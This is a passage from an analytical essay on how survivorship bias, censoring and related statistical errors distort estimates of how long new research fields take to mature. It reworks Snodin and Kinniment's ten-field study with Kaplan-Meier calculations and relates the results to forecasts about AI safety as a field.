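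Physics has a similar case in lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of particles on a grid of points, often using random sampling. Ackermann distinguishes surges of research that revive an existing field, as happened here, from surges that create a new specialty, such as the study of programmed cell death. Both kinds produce lasting knowledge, but only the second would add an entry to a list of new fields.

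Absorption can also look like decline. Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, discuss what sociologists call obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so familiar that researchers stop citing the work that introduced it. A falling citation count can therefore mean that researchers have either abandoned an idea or accepted it.

### Cases that are hard to classify

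Cold fusion was a fast failure by number of researchers, but it became a slow non-starter in the sense that some people kept working on it. Its annual output fell by 70% within two years of the 1990 peak. A few people continued to publish, some of them using new names for the field such as "low energy nuclear reactions", and 20 items still appeared in 2001, the year Ackermann had to choose as an arbitrary end date.

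Whether cognitive science counts as a successful field depends on the standard. It looks established by Snodin's, since it has a journal dating from 1977, a professional society and degree programmes, and can evidently attract money and students. But its founders wanted to combine psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy and other subjects into a single science of the mind. In 2019, Núñez and colleagues examined two indicators drawn from publications and two from institutions, and concluded that cognitive science had remained a collection of disciplines without becoming a coherent field.

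The forum commenter's claim about 30 to 40 years concerned normal science, which requires a shared framework. If that is the end point, cognitive science could count as a slow non-starter after more than forty years, although it counts as a success by Snodin's end point. Requiring a shared framework is arguably a demanding standard, since many productive sciences contain groups that barely talk to each other, and researchers can learn a lot about the mind without agreeing on a common theory.

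Medicines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, show how a list of failed fields can mislead if it is compiled too early. In 1990 researchers found that mouse muscle cells could produce a chosen protein after being injected with mRNA. But the molecule broke down easily and provoked inflammation, and it attracted little interest from funders. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted Katalin Karikó, who had failed to win grants to work on it. Someone listing failed fields that year might well have included mRNA medicine. A decade later, Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of the molecule's building blocks could avoid much of the immune reaction. By the end of 2020, regulators had authorised two mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

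Cancer immunotherapy also started slowly. The research team's summary of *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), a study of sudden drops in attention to biomedical subfields, contrasts an important immunotherapy paper with one on cardiac stem cells. The immunotherapy paper attracted attention slowly but spread widely, and it belonged to a line of work that won a Nobel Prize in 2018. The stem-cell paper, which suggested that bone marrow cells could regenerate heart tissue, was popular at once, but interest collapsed after other scientists could not reproduce the findings.

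People remember these reversals because they are surprising. They show that a field can recover after looking like a dead end for years, but not how often that happens.

### Keywords, ideas and topics

Researchers can get around the shortage of case studies by using large databases to list every new term in a literature and see what became of it, including the terms nobody remembers. But they can only track what a computer can identify, which makes it hard to track fields themselves.

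In *Measuring scientific buzz*, Vasan and West (2018) took the author-supplied keywords that first appeared in artificial intelligence papers between 2003 and 2014 and checked whether they were used again by 2016. Nearly 80% did not last beyond their first year, and only 8.85% appeared in more than four papers.

This does not mean that 80% of would-be fields die in a year, because authors choose their own keywords, and many are presumably just unusual descriptions of familiar work. Vasan and West merged variants such as "neural network" and "neural-network", but deliberately did little other cleaning, so a renamed idea could count as one death and one birth. The keywords from 2014 also had only two years to reappear.

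Even a keyword's decline may be temporary. The strongest surge Vasan and West found was for neural networks, between 1991 and 2000. An analyst in 2005 could have concluded that the excitement was over, but neural networks later became the basis of most modern AI.

Cheng and colleagues worked on a far larger scale. They used software to extract 624,934 ideas, in the form of phrases, from the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles in the Web of Science, a database covering every scientific field. Of those ideas, 56,540 first appeared in 1993 or later, and the team followed them until 2016.

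They write that the vast majority of new ideas are published only a few times, but they give no percentage for those that spread widely. Their other numbers suggest that the ideas they followed did better than that. On average, an idea appeared in 21 articles a year according to their summary statistics, or 27 according to the text. A few very popular ideas raise those averages, with the most successful reaching 4,703 articles in a single year. But in their statistical model, a typical idea still appeared in about 9 to 12 articles a year at the age of 14. The numbers are probably this high because very obscure ideas never entered the data, since software has difficulty recognising a phrase that almost nobody repeats.

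Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their data, which include only published ideas. Publication is itself a kind of success, and the data omit ideas that reviewers rejected or researchers abandoned in the laboratory.

The study is more informative about how ideas grow. Nearly all of them started slowly. One of the best predictors of later spread was whether authors kept using an idea alongside the same set of established ideas, which suggests that its meaning had settled. A large difference in this consistency (one standard deviation) was associated with only one to three extra articles a year in an idea's first seven years, but with about 15 a year by years 21 to 23. An idea that will eventually spread widely can therefore look very much like one that won't for most of its first decade. Anyone judging mRNA medicine in 1995 would have faced this difficulty.

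Ideas also spread less when the people using them mostly collaborated with each other. Similarly, the study of collapses found that, among 28,504 biomedical subfields, those whose findings stayed within a small social circle were more likely to suddenly lose attention. Neither result proves that isolation causes failure, since outsiders may have good reasons to ignore an idea.

*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* cannot supply a general failure rate, because it defines a collapse as an extreme fall in citations, using a cut-off of 0.5%, and a looser cut-off would have produced more collapses. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields went on receiving new grants. New funding typically peaked about seven years before the collapse and then declined more slowly than attention did. A subfield can therefore look healthy to its funders after most researchers have lost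 interest, which matters for any end point that relies on a field's ability to attract money.

Professional indexers also maintain lists of biomedical topics. In *Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Field and Their Characteristics*, Lu, Yang and Wang (2021) followed 1,279 subject headings that the indexers had added between 2001 and 2010. Of the topics that became popular, about 21% did not stay popular and another 14% fluctuated. They classified the topics that had not become popular as "not yet emerged", which allows for the possibility that they will emerge later.

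Lu and colleagues dropped any heading that the indexers had since deleted, because they wanted to trace each term's use over time. But some of the deleted headings may have covered topics that failed, so the sample probably makes new topics look somewhat more durable than they were.

Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, gives more recent rates for topics in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Over three years, 1.4% of the topics tripled their annual number of records to at least 100, while 9.4% shrank by at least 30%. The share that shrank ranged from 3.6% for topics assessed in 2017 to 15.8% for those assessed in 2022. A failure rate from one period may therefore be a poor guide to another, even with the same database and definition of failure.

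The 80% of keywords that vanish and the 9.4% of PubMed topics that shrink substantially can't be compared directly, because losing 30% of its papers is much less serious for a topic than disappearing. Keywords also enter the count more easily. Any author can invent one in a few seconds, but a topic needs some history in the literature before anyone can measure its decline. A count that requires topics to achieve more before they are included will miss more of the early deaths.

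### Singh's 175 arXiv categories

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, came closer to studying whole fields. They used about 1.46 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. They treated each of arXiv's 175 subject categories, which researchers choose from a list when they post a paper, as a field.

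They then kept only the categories that met three conditions:

- at least ten years of activity
- a single peak
- a peak at least three years from either end of the data

This left 72. For each, they calculated the category's share of all arXiv papers in each year and fitted a curve called a Gumbel distribution:

G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−z) · e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β

Here t is the number of years since the first paper, α is the year of the peak, and β sets the curve's width. The curve rises faster than it falls, with about 37% of its area before the peak and 63% after. It fitted 66 of the 72 fields.

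Singh and colleagues conclude that fields consistently rise and fall in this way. The fit is impressive, since two numbers are enough to describe the history of very different subjects. But their selection conditions guarantee much of the general pattern, because any category with a single peak well inside the data must have risen before it and fallen after it. Their discovery is the shape of the rise and fall among categories that had both. The 66 good fits are 92% of the categories they tested, but only 38% of the 175 they started with.

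The conditions exclude some important kinds of field, including categories that were still growing when the data ended in 2018, which had no visible decline, and categories that faded and then revived, which had two peaks. Singh and colleagues had practical reasons, because a single-peaked curve cannot describe several waves of interest, and they say that later work should include such fields. But a forecaster who used the 72 as a reference class would have no examples of a field like neural networks, which declined and came back.

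Polywater failed fast, but it would probably pass all three tests, including the ten-year condition, if counted from its first papers in 1962. Its papers span 13 years, with one peak in the middle. It would be excluded because it would never have had an arXiv category. ArXiv's administrators create categories for subjects that already have a substantial community, so most failures are missing before anyone applies a condition.

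This also limits what the study can show about how successful fields begin. Papers from a field's earliest stage averaged about two authors, compared with 4.5 in its late decline, and the early authors had worked in many more subjects. Perhaps small teams with broad interests help to start fields, but the failures missing from the study may have begun the same way.

A field's start date in the data can also be much later than its actual origin. Combinatorics, one of the 72, is a branch of mathematics centuries older than arXiv, which opened in 1991, but its start date is the year when specialists began posting papers there. Decline here means a falling share of arXiv papers. ArXiv as a whole grew by roughly 12% a year, doubling about every six years, so a field whose output grew by 5% a year would appear to be shrinking.

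ArXiv categories are also much larger than the communities field-builders usually try to create. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) draws on older work by sociologists and historians of science to suggest that a mature research specialty has about 100 members. With around 10 million active authors, science would then have roughly 100,000 specialties. A single arXiv category could contain many of these, and most could appear or die without visibly changing its total.

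Cheng's ideas have the opposite problem, in that many are too small or too strange to be fields. The successful examples include "gene ontology", a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, which grew from 11 authors in 1999 to 6,154 in 2016 and developed a research community. They also include Hurricane Katrina, YouTube and Harry Potter. If polywater appeared today, counting phrases would probably reveal its rise and fall, but not whether it was a field. In the arXiv data it would be at most a small bump in chemical physics.

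## Which way missing fields push an estimate

A historian's list of research fields could leave out polywater because it collapsed, which would make fields look more successful than they are. It could also leave out law and economics because academic lawyers took it over, which would make fields look less successful. Survivorship bias can therefore push an estimate in either direction, so pointing it out in an argument about AI safety does not by itself support either side.

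Finding the direction requires separating two quantities. Let p be the chance that an attempt to build a field ever leads to maturity, and let F(t) be the share of successful attempts that get there within t years. The chance that a new attempt matures within t years is then

p × F(t).

Any collection of success stories, such as Bridgespan's fifteen campaigns, can supply only F(t). Snodin's 18-year median means that a field has an even chance of being established within 18 years only if p is 1.

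Medical statisticians make the same split because some patients never relapse, however long doctors follow them. *Approximate Bayesian inference for mixture cure models* (2018) gives the share of patients who have not had the event by time t as η + (1 − η)S(t), where η is the share who will never have it and S(t) is the share of the others who have not yet had it. Subtracting this from 1 gives (1 − η)(1 − S(t)), which is p × F(t) in different notation. Standard models leave out the η group and so implicitly assume that everyone has the event eventually, as *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model* (2021) points out. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) warns against using cure models to classify individuals, because they describe groups, so even a perfect estimate of p would not show whether AI safety will mature.

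Medical research also has real figures from both forward and backward counts. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a forward count of 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983, that promised a major clinical use for a laboratory finding. By 2003, researchers had published randomised trials of 27 of the technologies. Only five were in licensed use when Ioannidis wrote, and one was in wide use. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reports a backward count from highly cited publications to the first description of each treatment. The median gap was 24 years, with the middle half between 14 and 44.

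The backward count includes only treatments that succeeded, so it can't show what share of treatments succeed. The forward count comes closer to p, but 27% is p × F(t) at 20 to 24 years, since some of the other 74 technologies could have reached a trial after 2003. Multiplying 27% by one half because half of successes take longer than 24 years would count the delay twice. It would also combine two different end points, a first trial and a highly cited publication.

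### An invented set of 100 fields

Suppose 100 groups each try to start a field, and 30 of the fields mature: 6 within 10 years, 15 within 20 and all 30 within 40. The other 70 never do. In this invented example, the share that matures within 20 years is 50% if we count only the fields that matured, but 15% if we count every attempt.

| Years since the start | Fields matured | Share of the 30 successes, F(t) | Share of all 100 attempts, p × F(t) |
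|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 20% | 6% |
| 20 | 15 | 50% | 15% |
| 40 | 30 | 100% | 30% |

A historian who has read only about the 30 successes would tell a new group that it has a 50% chance of maturing within 20 years, when the true figure is 15%. The historian is right that a typical success takes about 20 years, but most attempts never mature.

If we add 20 forgotten successes that larger fields absorbed, all of which matured within 10 years, there are now 120 attempts and 50 successes, so p rises from 30% to 42%. The chance of maturing within 20 years rises to 35 in 120, or 29%, nearly double the previous figure. The typical success now takes about 10 years, because 26 of the 50 had matured by then.

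The historian was therefore too optimistic about a new group's chances and too pessimistic about how long success takes. Adding twenty forgotten quick successes would not bring the chance of success within 20 years up to 50%. With x of them, that chance is (15 + x)/(100 + x), which reaches one half only when x is 70, the same as the number of failures. Whether that many is plausible depends largely on how small a line of work can be and still count as a field.

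Some absorbed fields, such as law and economics, were slow. Adding forgotten cases like that would raise p while making the typical success longer.

### Fields that have already lasted ten years

The odds in the table are for a group starting today, but the forum commenter estimates that alignment is already 10 to 15 years old. Because AI safety has already lasted longer than the fields that failed quickly, those failures should not lower the estimate of its chances.

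In the invented example, suppose that 50 of the 70 failures collapse within ten years and the other 20 carry on as slow non-starters. At year ten, 44 fields are still going without having matured: the 20 non-starters and 24 that will mature later. Nine of the 44, or 20%, mature by year 20. If all 70 failures were slow non-starters, 94 fields would still be going at year ten, and the chance of maturing by year 20 would be 9 in 94, or 10%. A historian who knew only the successes would estimate the chance at 9 in 24, or 38%.

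Adding the 20 forgotten quick successes changes none of these figures, because all 20 matured before year ten. They are good evidence against the claim that new fields always take decades, but they give little reason for optimism about a field that is already older than they were when they matured. An optimist could reply that AI safety's age should be counted from a later date, such as when substantial funding arrived, which would make it young enough to be a quick success. That is reasonable, but the optimist would have to date the comparison fields in the same way.

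For a field of alignment's age, leaving out slow non-starters affects the estimate more than leaving out fast failures. A forecaster with limited time should look for the slow non-starters first.

### Unfinished and recent fields

The example so far has assumed that every attempt's outcome is known. Real lists include fields that people are still trying to build, and these are censored, as cryonics was in 2017. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) gives the example of a coma patient who has not yet woken. Dropping such patients would be unwise, because they may differ from the others in ways that explain why they are still unconscious.

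The same goes for Snodin's two unestablished fields, which had been going for 31 and 40 years. Dropping unfinished fields makes success look quicker than it is, because slow fields are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting them all as failures would be premature. It is safer to record what is known, for instance that the younger field will take more than 31 years to mature, if it ever does.

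Right truncation is a worse problem than censoring, because a censored field is still on the list, while a right-truncated one is missing until it matures. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain this with a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within 5. The later patients would seem to die faster even if the disease had not changed.

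Historians who collect successes have the same problem with recent fields. If all 100 invented fields had started 20 years ago, only 15 of the 30 eventual successes would be visible today. Assuming that the nine from the second decade are evenly spaced, the median time for those 15 would be about 12 years, while the true median is 20. If the fields had started ten years ago, every visible success would have taken ten years or less. A historian who sorted successes by founding date would therefore see newer fields maturing faster, and might credit the internet or better funding even if the pace hadn't changed. An optimist who argues that modern fields mature quickly needs to rule out this effect.

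Collecting more successes does not solve the problem. Seaman and colleagues show that if observation stops after 20 years, the data are compatible with any share of cases taking longer than that. A curve that fits the first 20 years perfectly may therefore be badly wrong about later years. Older fields are more informative because they have had more time to succeed. If nearly every success among fields founded a century ago took less than 30 years, slower successes are probably rare, though a small group could still be far slower.

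### Fields that are easy to find because they are slow

A forecaster who lists the fields that have not yet matured today will overestimate how long fields take to mature, because a field that takes 40 years stays on that list four times as long as one that takes 10.

Dementia researchers faced this problem when they estimated survival from people who already had the disease, because patients who declined rapidly had often died before a study could include them. *A reevaluation of the duration of survival after the onset of dementia* corrected for this with data on older people across Canada, and the estimated median survival fell from 6.6 years to 3.3.

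Suppose that equal numbers of 10-year and 40-year fields start every year. Their average time to maturity is 25 years, but on any given day four out of five fields in progress are 40-year fields, so the average among fields in progress is 34 years. In general, if fields start at a steady rate, this second average is μ + σ²/μ, where μ is the true average and σ² is the variance, so the error is larger when the times differ more. *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data* (2025) calls the medical version of the steady-rate assumption the "stable disease assumption." A steady rate would be a doubtful assumption for a decade when people were founding unusually many fields.

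Slow failures are also more likely to be noticed than fast ones. On a random date, a particular non-starter that lasted 40 years is about 13 times as likely to be still going as a particular failure that lasted 3. People asked to name a failed field may well think of cryonics for this reason. A list made from such answers would contain too few fast failures and make failure look slower than it is.

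Snodin also points out that the project favoured large fields when choosing its ten technology fields, partly because they were easier to research. Large fields may take longer than usual to become established, which would make the 18-year median too long for an ordinary field.

### Dead fields as a competing outcome

If a field collapses before it matures, statisticians call the collapse a competing event, because it prevents the outcome they are waiting for. A censored field is one that had not matured when observation stopped but still might. Treating a field that collapsed after five years as censored at five years therefore wrongly implies that it could still mature.

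Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, use five patients with hip replacements to show how treating deaths as censoring raises the estimated risk of needing a new implant. One patient dies after 3 years, one needs a new implant after 5, one dies after 7, and two are alive with their original implants after 10. If the analyst treats deaths as censoring, the first patient drops out of the calculation before the implant fails, so the estimated risk is one in four, or 25%. The actual figure is one in five, or 20%. In Danish data on 84,843 hip replacements, the same choice raised the estimated ten-year risk from 7.2% to 8.5%.

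The Danish error was modest because only 18.4% of the patients had died within ten years. The error could be much larger for fields. Suppose the 70 hypothetical failures all collapse before the first success matures. An analyst who treats them as censored removes all 70 from the calculation, leaving 30 fields, half of which mature within 20 years. The estimate is again 50%, the same as if the analyst had never known about the failures.

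The 50% figure answers a different question. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* reports that researchers have interpreted such estimates as the probability of an event in an ideal world without the other events. For fields, this would be a world in which a donor keeps every field alive. The figure might interest a donor who intends to do that for AI safety, but it assumes that the dead fields would have matured at the same rate as the survivors. That assumption fails for polywater, which did not exist and so could not have become a mature field with any amount of funding.

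Absorption is a competing outcome if maturity requires an independent field with its own funding, because absorption prevents that. But if the goal is for AI developers to have reliable safety methods and use them, AI safety could be absorbed into ordinary engineering and still succeed.

### Limits on what the missing cases could change

Nobody can count fields that left no trace, which is the obvious objection to all these corrections. The figure of 20 forgotten successes in the invented example was arbitrary, and an optimist could as easily have chosen 200. This is a good objection to any single corrected estimate, but a weaker one to a range.

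*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses a similar problem from early in the pandemic, when only about 1.2% of Italians had been tested. With no assumption about everyone else, the possible infection rates covered a range almost 99 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was credible because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts. With an allowance for false negatives, this assumption put the infection rate between 0.3% and 51%. That range is still very wide, but it was enough to show that at most 8.6% of infected Italians had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

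The same reasoning works for fields. Let v be the share of all attempts that appear in the record, and let a be the share of recorded attempts that matured within t years. Without further assumptions, the chance of maturing within t years lies between

v × a and v × a + (1 − v).

The lower limit assumes that every missing field failed to mature in time, and the upper limit assumes that every one succeeded. In the original invented example, 30% of fields are recorded (v) and 50% of those matured within 20 years (a), so the chance that a field matures within 20 years lies between 15% and 85%. If the missing fields did no better overall than the recorded ones, the upper limit falls to a, or 50%.

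That upper limit does not depend on v, so a historian with no idea how many fields are missing could still read a collection of success stories as showing that the chance is at most 50%. The assumption is riskier here than in the pandemic, because absorption can hide fields that did very well. But it fails only if more than half of the missing fields matured within 20 years, and an optimist who rejects the limit would have to argue that they did.

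Historians may also be able to estimate a minimum number of missing cases. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) did this for medieval stories of chivalry and heroism in *Forgotten Books*. Of the 799 surviving works they counted, 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two. When many works survive in only one copy, many others have probably been lost. Using an estimator from ecology, they put the minimum number of lost works at about 326²/(2 × 143), or 372, so at most about 68% of the original works survive.

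A historian could try this with several independently compiled lists of failed fields. If 40 failures appeared on only one list and 10 on exactly two, the formula would give an estimate of at least 80 more that appeared on none. That minimum would be useful, but lists copied from each other would overlap too much and make it too low. Groups that broke up before anyone named their work would also be hard to capture, since no list could include them.

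### The direction of each error

The table below considers each error separately, assuming the rest of the list is sound. A pessimist here is someone who thinks AI safety will not mature in time. Most of the corrections support the pessimist, so an optimist who objects to the historical argument by citing survivorship bias in general may weaken their own case. The optimist needs evidence of a particular kind of missing case, mainly quick successes. The number of corrections favoring each side does not settle the matter, since one large error can outweigh several small ones.

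| Error | Estimate of p | Estimated duration of successes | Correcting it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast failures are missing | Too high | Unaffected | The pessimist about new fields; nobody once a field has outlived them |
| Slow non-starters are missing | Too high | Unaffected | The pessimist |
| Quick absorbed successes are missing | Too low | Too long | The optimist, if AI safety is still young enough to be a quick success |
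| Slow absorbed successes are missing | Too low | Too short | The pessimist if AI arrives soon, the optimist if it takes decades |
| The analyst drops unfinished fields | Wrong in either direction | Too short | Usually the pessimist |
| Recent fields appear only if they have matured | Impossible to estimate from these data | Too short | The pessimist |
| Long-running fields are over-represented | Wrong in either direction | Too long | Usually the optimist |
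| The analyst treats dead fields as censored | Too high | Unaffected or too long | The pessimist |

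## A study of ten technology fields that counts the unfinished ones

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment's study, the source of the 18-year median, avoids one of these errors by including unfinished fields. Eight of its ten technology fields became established, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. The other two were still not established after 31 and 40 years when they finished the study in about 2021. With so few cases, a reader can redo the arithmetic by hand and see which results depend on a single field.

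### How Snodin and Kinniment chose the fields

Snodin and Kinniment wanted a sample that would help people forecast important new technologies. They looked for well-defined fields that had a clear technological goal and in which academics did a significant share of the work, and they preferred recent, large fields. They collected data on reusable spaceflight but dropped it because, according to the project's *Overview*, most of the development happened outside universities. The sample is therefore a poor guide to technologies that companies or armed forces develop mostly by themselves.

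Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* gives the year each field was established and their reason for choosing that year.

| Field | Established | Main reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought its researchers together |
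| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Scientists made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits (genes engineered to control one another) | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* demonstrated the first examples |
| DNA nanotechnology (tiny structures built from DNA) | 2001 | A large US nanotechnology programme began, and several groups were active |
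| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat | 2013 | Tasters ate a laboratory-grown hamburger at a public event |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Not established | |
| Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS) | Not established | |

Atomically precise manufacturing is another name for Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus about whether it is feasible. SENS is a programme to combat ageing by repairing the damage that builds up in the body. *Timeline of SENS Research Foundation* reports that some scientists who study ageing support it and others have criticised it.

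A field counts as established in this study if it can expect steady funding from varied sources, many research groups regularly seek funding to work on it, and its members agree on the main problems. The events in the table meet these conditions to different degrees. The Dartmouth workshop helped AI researchers agree on their aims, but a single workshop is weaker evidence that many groups were seeking funding. For DNA nanotechnology, Snodin accepted "at least a few different groups" as enough.

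Hindsight may have influenced some of the dates. Kinniment chose 2005 for RNA vaccines after they had succeeded against COVID-19. An observer in 2005 would have known that researchers had solved an important safety problem, but not that the solution would lead to a thriving field.

The study also records only the first time a field became established, without checking whether it stayed that way. Snodin concedes that AI may have stopped being self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000. Someone who wants to know when a field became permanently secure might choose a much later date for AI.

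### Twenty-nine factors and one judge per field

Snodin and Kinniment were mainly interested in what happens to a field before it becomes established. They chose 29 factors that might help a field grow, such as an influential paper, a network of researchers or a prestigious advocate. For each year of a field's history, usually from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether each factor was present. The factor "early prototypes exist" required a physical device with at least part of the technology's intended function, so an early fusion machine qualified even if it produced far too little energy to be useful.

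They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, or 5 to 6 on each of two they already knew well. They relied mostly on Wikipedia and web searches, which often led them to skim papers or books. When they found no evidence for a factor, they often recorded it as absent. A well-documented field such as fusion would therefore tend to score higher than an obscure one, even if both had developed the same way.

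The number of factors present was closely related to whether a field was established. Fields with fewer than about 13 factors were very unlikely to be established, and those with more than about 19 were very likely to be. But part of this relationship is true by definition, because one factor was a network of at least about five researchers in regular contact, and it is hard to imagine an established field without one.

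The way they chose the dates may also have strengthened the relationship, because they did not judge the dates independently of the factors. Snodin judged both for DNA nanotechnology and atomically precise manufacturing, and Kinniment judged both for the other eight fields. Snodin worried that someone choosing among several plausible dates might prefer a year when many factors appeared. *Overview* calls the dates the most subjective part of the work and says the factor data often helped in choosing them.

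Snodin checked for this bias by testing how well the number of factors in one year predicted establishment in another, up to 30 years earlier or later. The fit was noticeably better when the two years were the same. Real breakthroughs, such as Shor's algorithm, could explain this because they change many things at once, but Snodin still found it "a bit suspicious" and avoided results that depended heavily on the exact dates.

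Snodin also repeated the analysis after dropping three fields at random, and again after shifting the dates at random, typically by about three years. The relationship between factors and establishment held in both tests. This suggests that the result does not depend on small errors in the data, but neither test can show whether it would hold if the sample included fields that the two researchers had never heard of.

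The researchers had hoped to replace their judgement with a rule based on the number of papers published. They gave this up because searches returned many irrelevant papers and probably missed relevant ones, especially from the years before a field had settled on its vocabulary. Even a perfect count might not have shown whether a field could sustain itself. For clean meat, a simple rule based on published papers put the start of rapid growth in 2006, seven years before Kinniment considered the field established.

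Errors of a few years affect the time to maturity less than they affect the factors. Kinniment was unsure about the 1955 date for fusion, which is about halfway between false reports of success in 1951 and the declassification of the research in 1958. Moving the date to either end of that range would change the average time to maturity across eight fields by at most half a year.

### The Kaplan-Meier method, step by step

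Snodin summarised the times with the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A simple average of the eight known times is 23.5 years, but it ignores the two unfinished fields, which have already taken longer than seven of the eight.

The method estimates the share of fields that are still not established after *t* years, written S(*t*). At each age when at least one field became established, it asks what fraction of the fields still under observation got past that age without becoming established. It then multiplies these fractions together:

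S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …, for every such age up to t.

Here n is the number of unestablished fields under observation just before that age, and d is the number that became established at it.

| Years since the start | Fields under observation (n) | Became established (d) | Fraction still not established | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.7 |
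| 17 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.3 |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0 |

Up to year 26, this method gives the same estimate as ordinary counting, 70%, because seven of the ten fields had become established. The results differ only later, because observation of two of the three remaining fields stopped at years 31 and 40. By year 63 only clean meat was left, so when it became established, the estimated share of established fields rose from 70% to 100%.

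The mean time to establishment is the area under this curve. Each term below multiplies the length of an interval by the share of fields not yet established during it:

5 × 1 + 11 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.5 + 37 × 0.3 = 31.4 years

This matches Snodin's reported mean of 31 years. Including the two unfinished fields therefore raises the mean about eight years above that of the successes alone.

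Including the two unfinished fields barely changes the median, which is 18 years for the eight successes (halfway between 17 and 19) and 19 years for all ten fields. Year 19 is the first age at which half of the ten had become established. The curve then stays at exactly one half until year 26, so any median from 19 to 26 years would fit the data about equally well.

The method assumes that the unfinished fields have the same prospects as the fields that remain under observation. This assumption is often reasonable in medicine, for example when a patient leaves a study after moving to another city. Here it implies that atomically precise manufacturing and SENS will do as well as clean meat did at the same age. A sceptic about either technology would reject this, and nothing in the data could refute them.

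The assumption's effect is clearest if each field starts with a weight of 0.1. When observation of the 31-year field stops, the method divides that field's weight between the two remaining fields. When observation of the 40-year field stops, the method gives all of its weight to clean meat, which then has a weight of 0.3. Clean meat therefore counts three times, and the mean of 31.4 years is the same as if both unfinished fields took exactly 63 years.

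Without that assumption, the data give only a minimum. If both fields had become established immediately after observation stopped, the mean for all ten would be 25.9 years. There is no maximum, because either field might never become established.

### The effect of clean meat

Snodin reports a 90% probability of establishment by year 63, but this figure is an artefact of one case. The estimated probability is 70% from year 26 until just before year 63, when it jumps to 100%, so any probability above 70% gives the same year. If clean meat had become established after 45 years, the same method would have given a 90% probability by year 45.

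Snodin says that these numbers are not forecasts for a typical field and that some fields presumably take more than 65 years. The 10% probability by year 5 is just as fragile, because it comes entirely from genetic circuits.

Without clean meat, nine fields remain, and seven of them became established by year 26. The curve falls to 2/9, or 22%, and stays there until observation stops at year 40. It never reaches zero, so the method can't estimate a mean or the time by which 90% of fields will be established. But the median is still 19 years.

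There is also good reason to doubt the 63 years. A reader suggested that Snodin and Kinniment might have counted clean meat from when someone first proposed it, but genetic circuits from a later kind of starting point, which could explain why clean meat was the slowest field and genetic circuits the quickest. Snodin replied that both counts start with the first deliberate work on the technology, which for clean meat was van Eelen's.

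The rule may have been the same, but it picked out work very different from a research field. According to Kinniment's rough project notes, *Clean Meat* describes van Eelen as a practising doctor who spent decades trying to grow muscle in his spare time and had little success raising money. NASA, which wanted food for long space flights, began funding research in about 1995. *Making Sense of Making Meat*, a history of the subject, also begins its account of laboratory research with NASA-funded work, and describes that research as nearly two decades old.

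If counted from 1995, clean meat would have taken 18 years, which would make it an ordinary case. Eight of the ten fields would then have become established by year 26, and the curve would level off at 20%. Both starting points are defensible, but van Eelen's is less useful for estimating how long a group of funded researchers will need.

The start date for SENS is also open to question. The study must have dated it from 1990 or earlier, because both unfinished fields had lasted at least 31 years by about 2021. But *Timeline of SENS Research Foundation* says that Aubrey de Grey and collaborators set out the programme in the 2000s. A 2001 start would shorten the observed period to about 20 years and raise the estimated chance of establishment by year 26 from 70% to 75%.

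By contrast, the exact ages of the unfinished fields do not affect the calculation as long as they are between 26 and 63 years. If neither has become established since the study, they are now about 36 and 45 years old, and five more years without success would not change any of the numbers. The method cannot account for those years because no other field became established at a similar age, although intuitively they should make a forecaster somewhat more pessimistic.

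### Adding non-starters to the sample

The Kaplan-Meier method corrects for unfinished fields on the list but not for fields missing from it. Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress without becoming established, and to find data on them, so they ended up with two such fields.

If the study had included ten more fields, each still not established after 40 years of observation, seven of the 20 fields would have become established by year 26. The estimated chance of a field becoming established by then would drop from 70% to 35%.

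| Fields included | Established by year 26 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight successes | 88% | 18 years | 23.5 years |
| All ten fields | 70% | 19 years | 31.4 years |
| All except clean meat | 78% | 19 years | Cannot be calculated |
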